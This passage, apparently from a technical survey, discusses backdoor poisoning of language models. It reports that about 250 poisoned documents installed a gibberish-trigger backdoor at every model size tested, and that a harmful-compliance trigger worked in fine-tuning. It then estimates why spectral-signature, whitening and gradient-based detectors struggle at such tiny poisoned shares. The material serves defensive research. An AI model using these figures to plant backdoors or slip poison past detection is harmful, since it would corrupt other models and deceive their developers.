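The lowest poisoning rate in these experiments, 1%, is still high for a model trained on text from across the internet. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) investigated how much poison it takes to backdoor such a model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

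In experiments by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, even as the number of clean samples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

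This is a problem for tests whose required separation grows as 1/√ε. If m of n documents are poisoned, ε is m/n, so the required separation grows as √(n/m). With m fixed, a hundred times as much clean data means the poison must lie ten times as far from the clean data to be detected. The table applies the lemma for spectral signatures and the rough limit for splitting a class into two clusters, both from earlier sections. Both conditions give the separation in standard deviations.

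| Data | Poisoned share | Lemma for spectral signatures | Limit for a two-cluster split |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class | 5% | 11 | 3.7 |
| Smallest language model | 0.0035% | 414 | 135 |
| Largest language model | 0.00016% | 1,936 | 632 |

Robust whitening reduces the separation required but not the number of samples. Under the guarantee for SPECTRE's filter, the required separation would only roughly double between the first row and the last. But even with just 32 dimensions, estimating the clean covariance at the largest model's poisoned share would take d²/ε², or about 400 trillion, samples. That model's training text would be only about 155 million documents if clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones. More data does not make up the shortfall, because with a fixed number of poisoned documents, n grows as 1/ε while the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε².

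These figures show how the requirements grow, but they don't prove that the poison is undetectable. The lemma gives only a sufficient condition, and its formulas need shares of samples, while the shares here are of tokens. Most importantly, Souly and colleagues measured whether the backdoor worked, not how far it moved the representations. A larger model might separate poisoned documents more widely, as Qi and colleagues' larger image network did, and a defender might find a layer and token position where the shift is very large. In the main experiment, the defender wouldn't need representations, because a filter for improbable text should catch documents full of random tokens.

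Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the constant number holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing code with a hidden flaw. Further training on clean text weakened one of the backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant.

The common procedure also requires training the model twice, which takes a great deal of compute at this scale. Using a small model to find the poison would take less compute, but the small model might not learn the backdoor. A model with 600 million parameters would normally train on about 12 billion tokens. A random sample of that size from the largest model's 260 billion tokens would contain only about 12 of the 250 poisoned documents, and even 100 were too few to install the backdoor.

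GradSentry scores each sample separately, so its scores do not weaken as clean data accumulates. On the two unpoisoned data sets where it did best, it discarded 0.06% of the samples. At that rate a developer would lose about 93,000 of 155 million clean documents, a small loss for removing 250 poisoned ones. But 250 scores among 155 million would hardly form a visible peak, so the developer would need another way to set the threshold. If answer length explains much of the signal, long documents might all have high entropy. Zhao and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and leave pretraining to future work.
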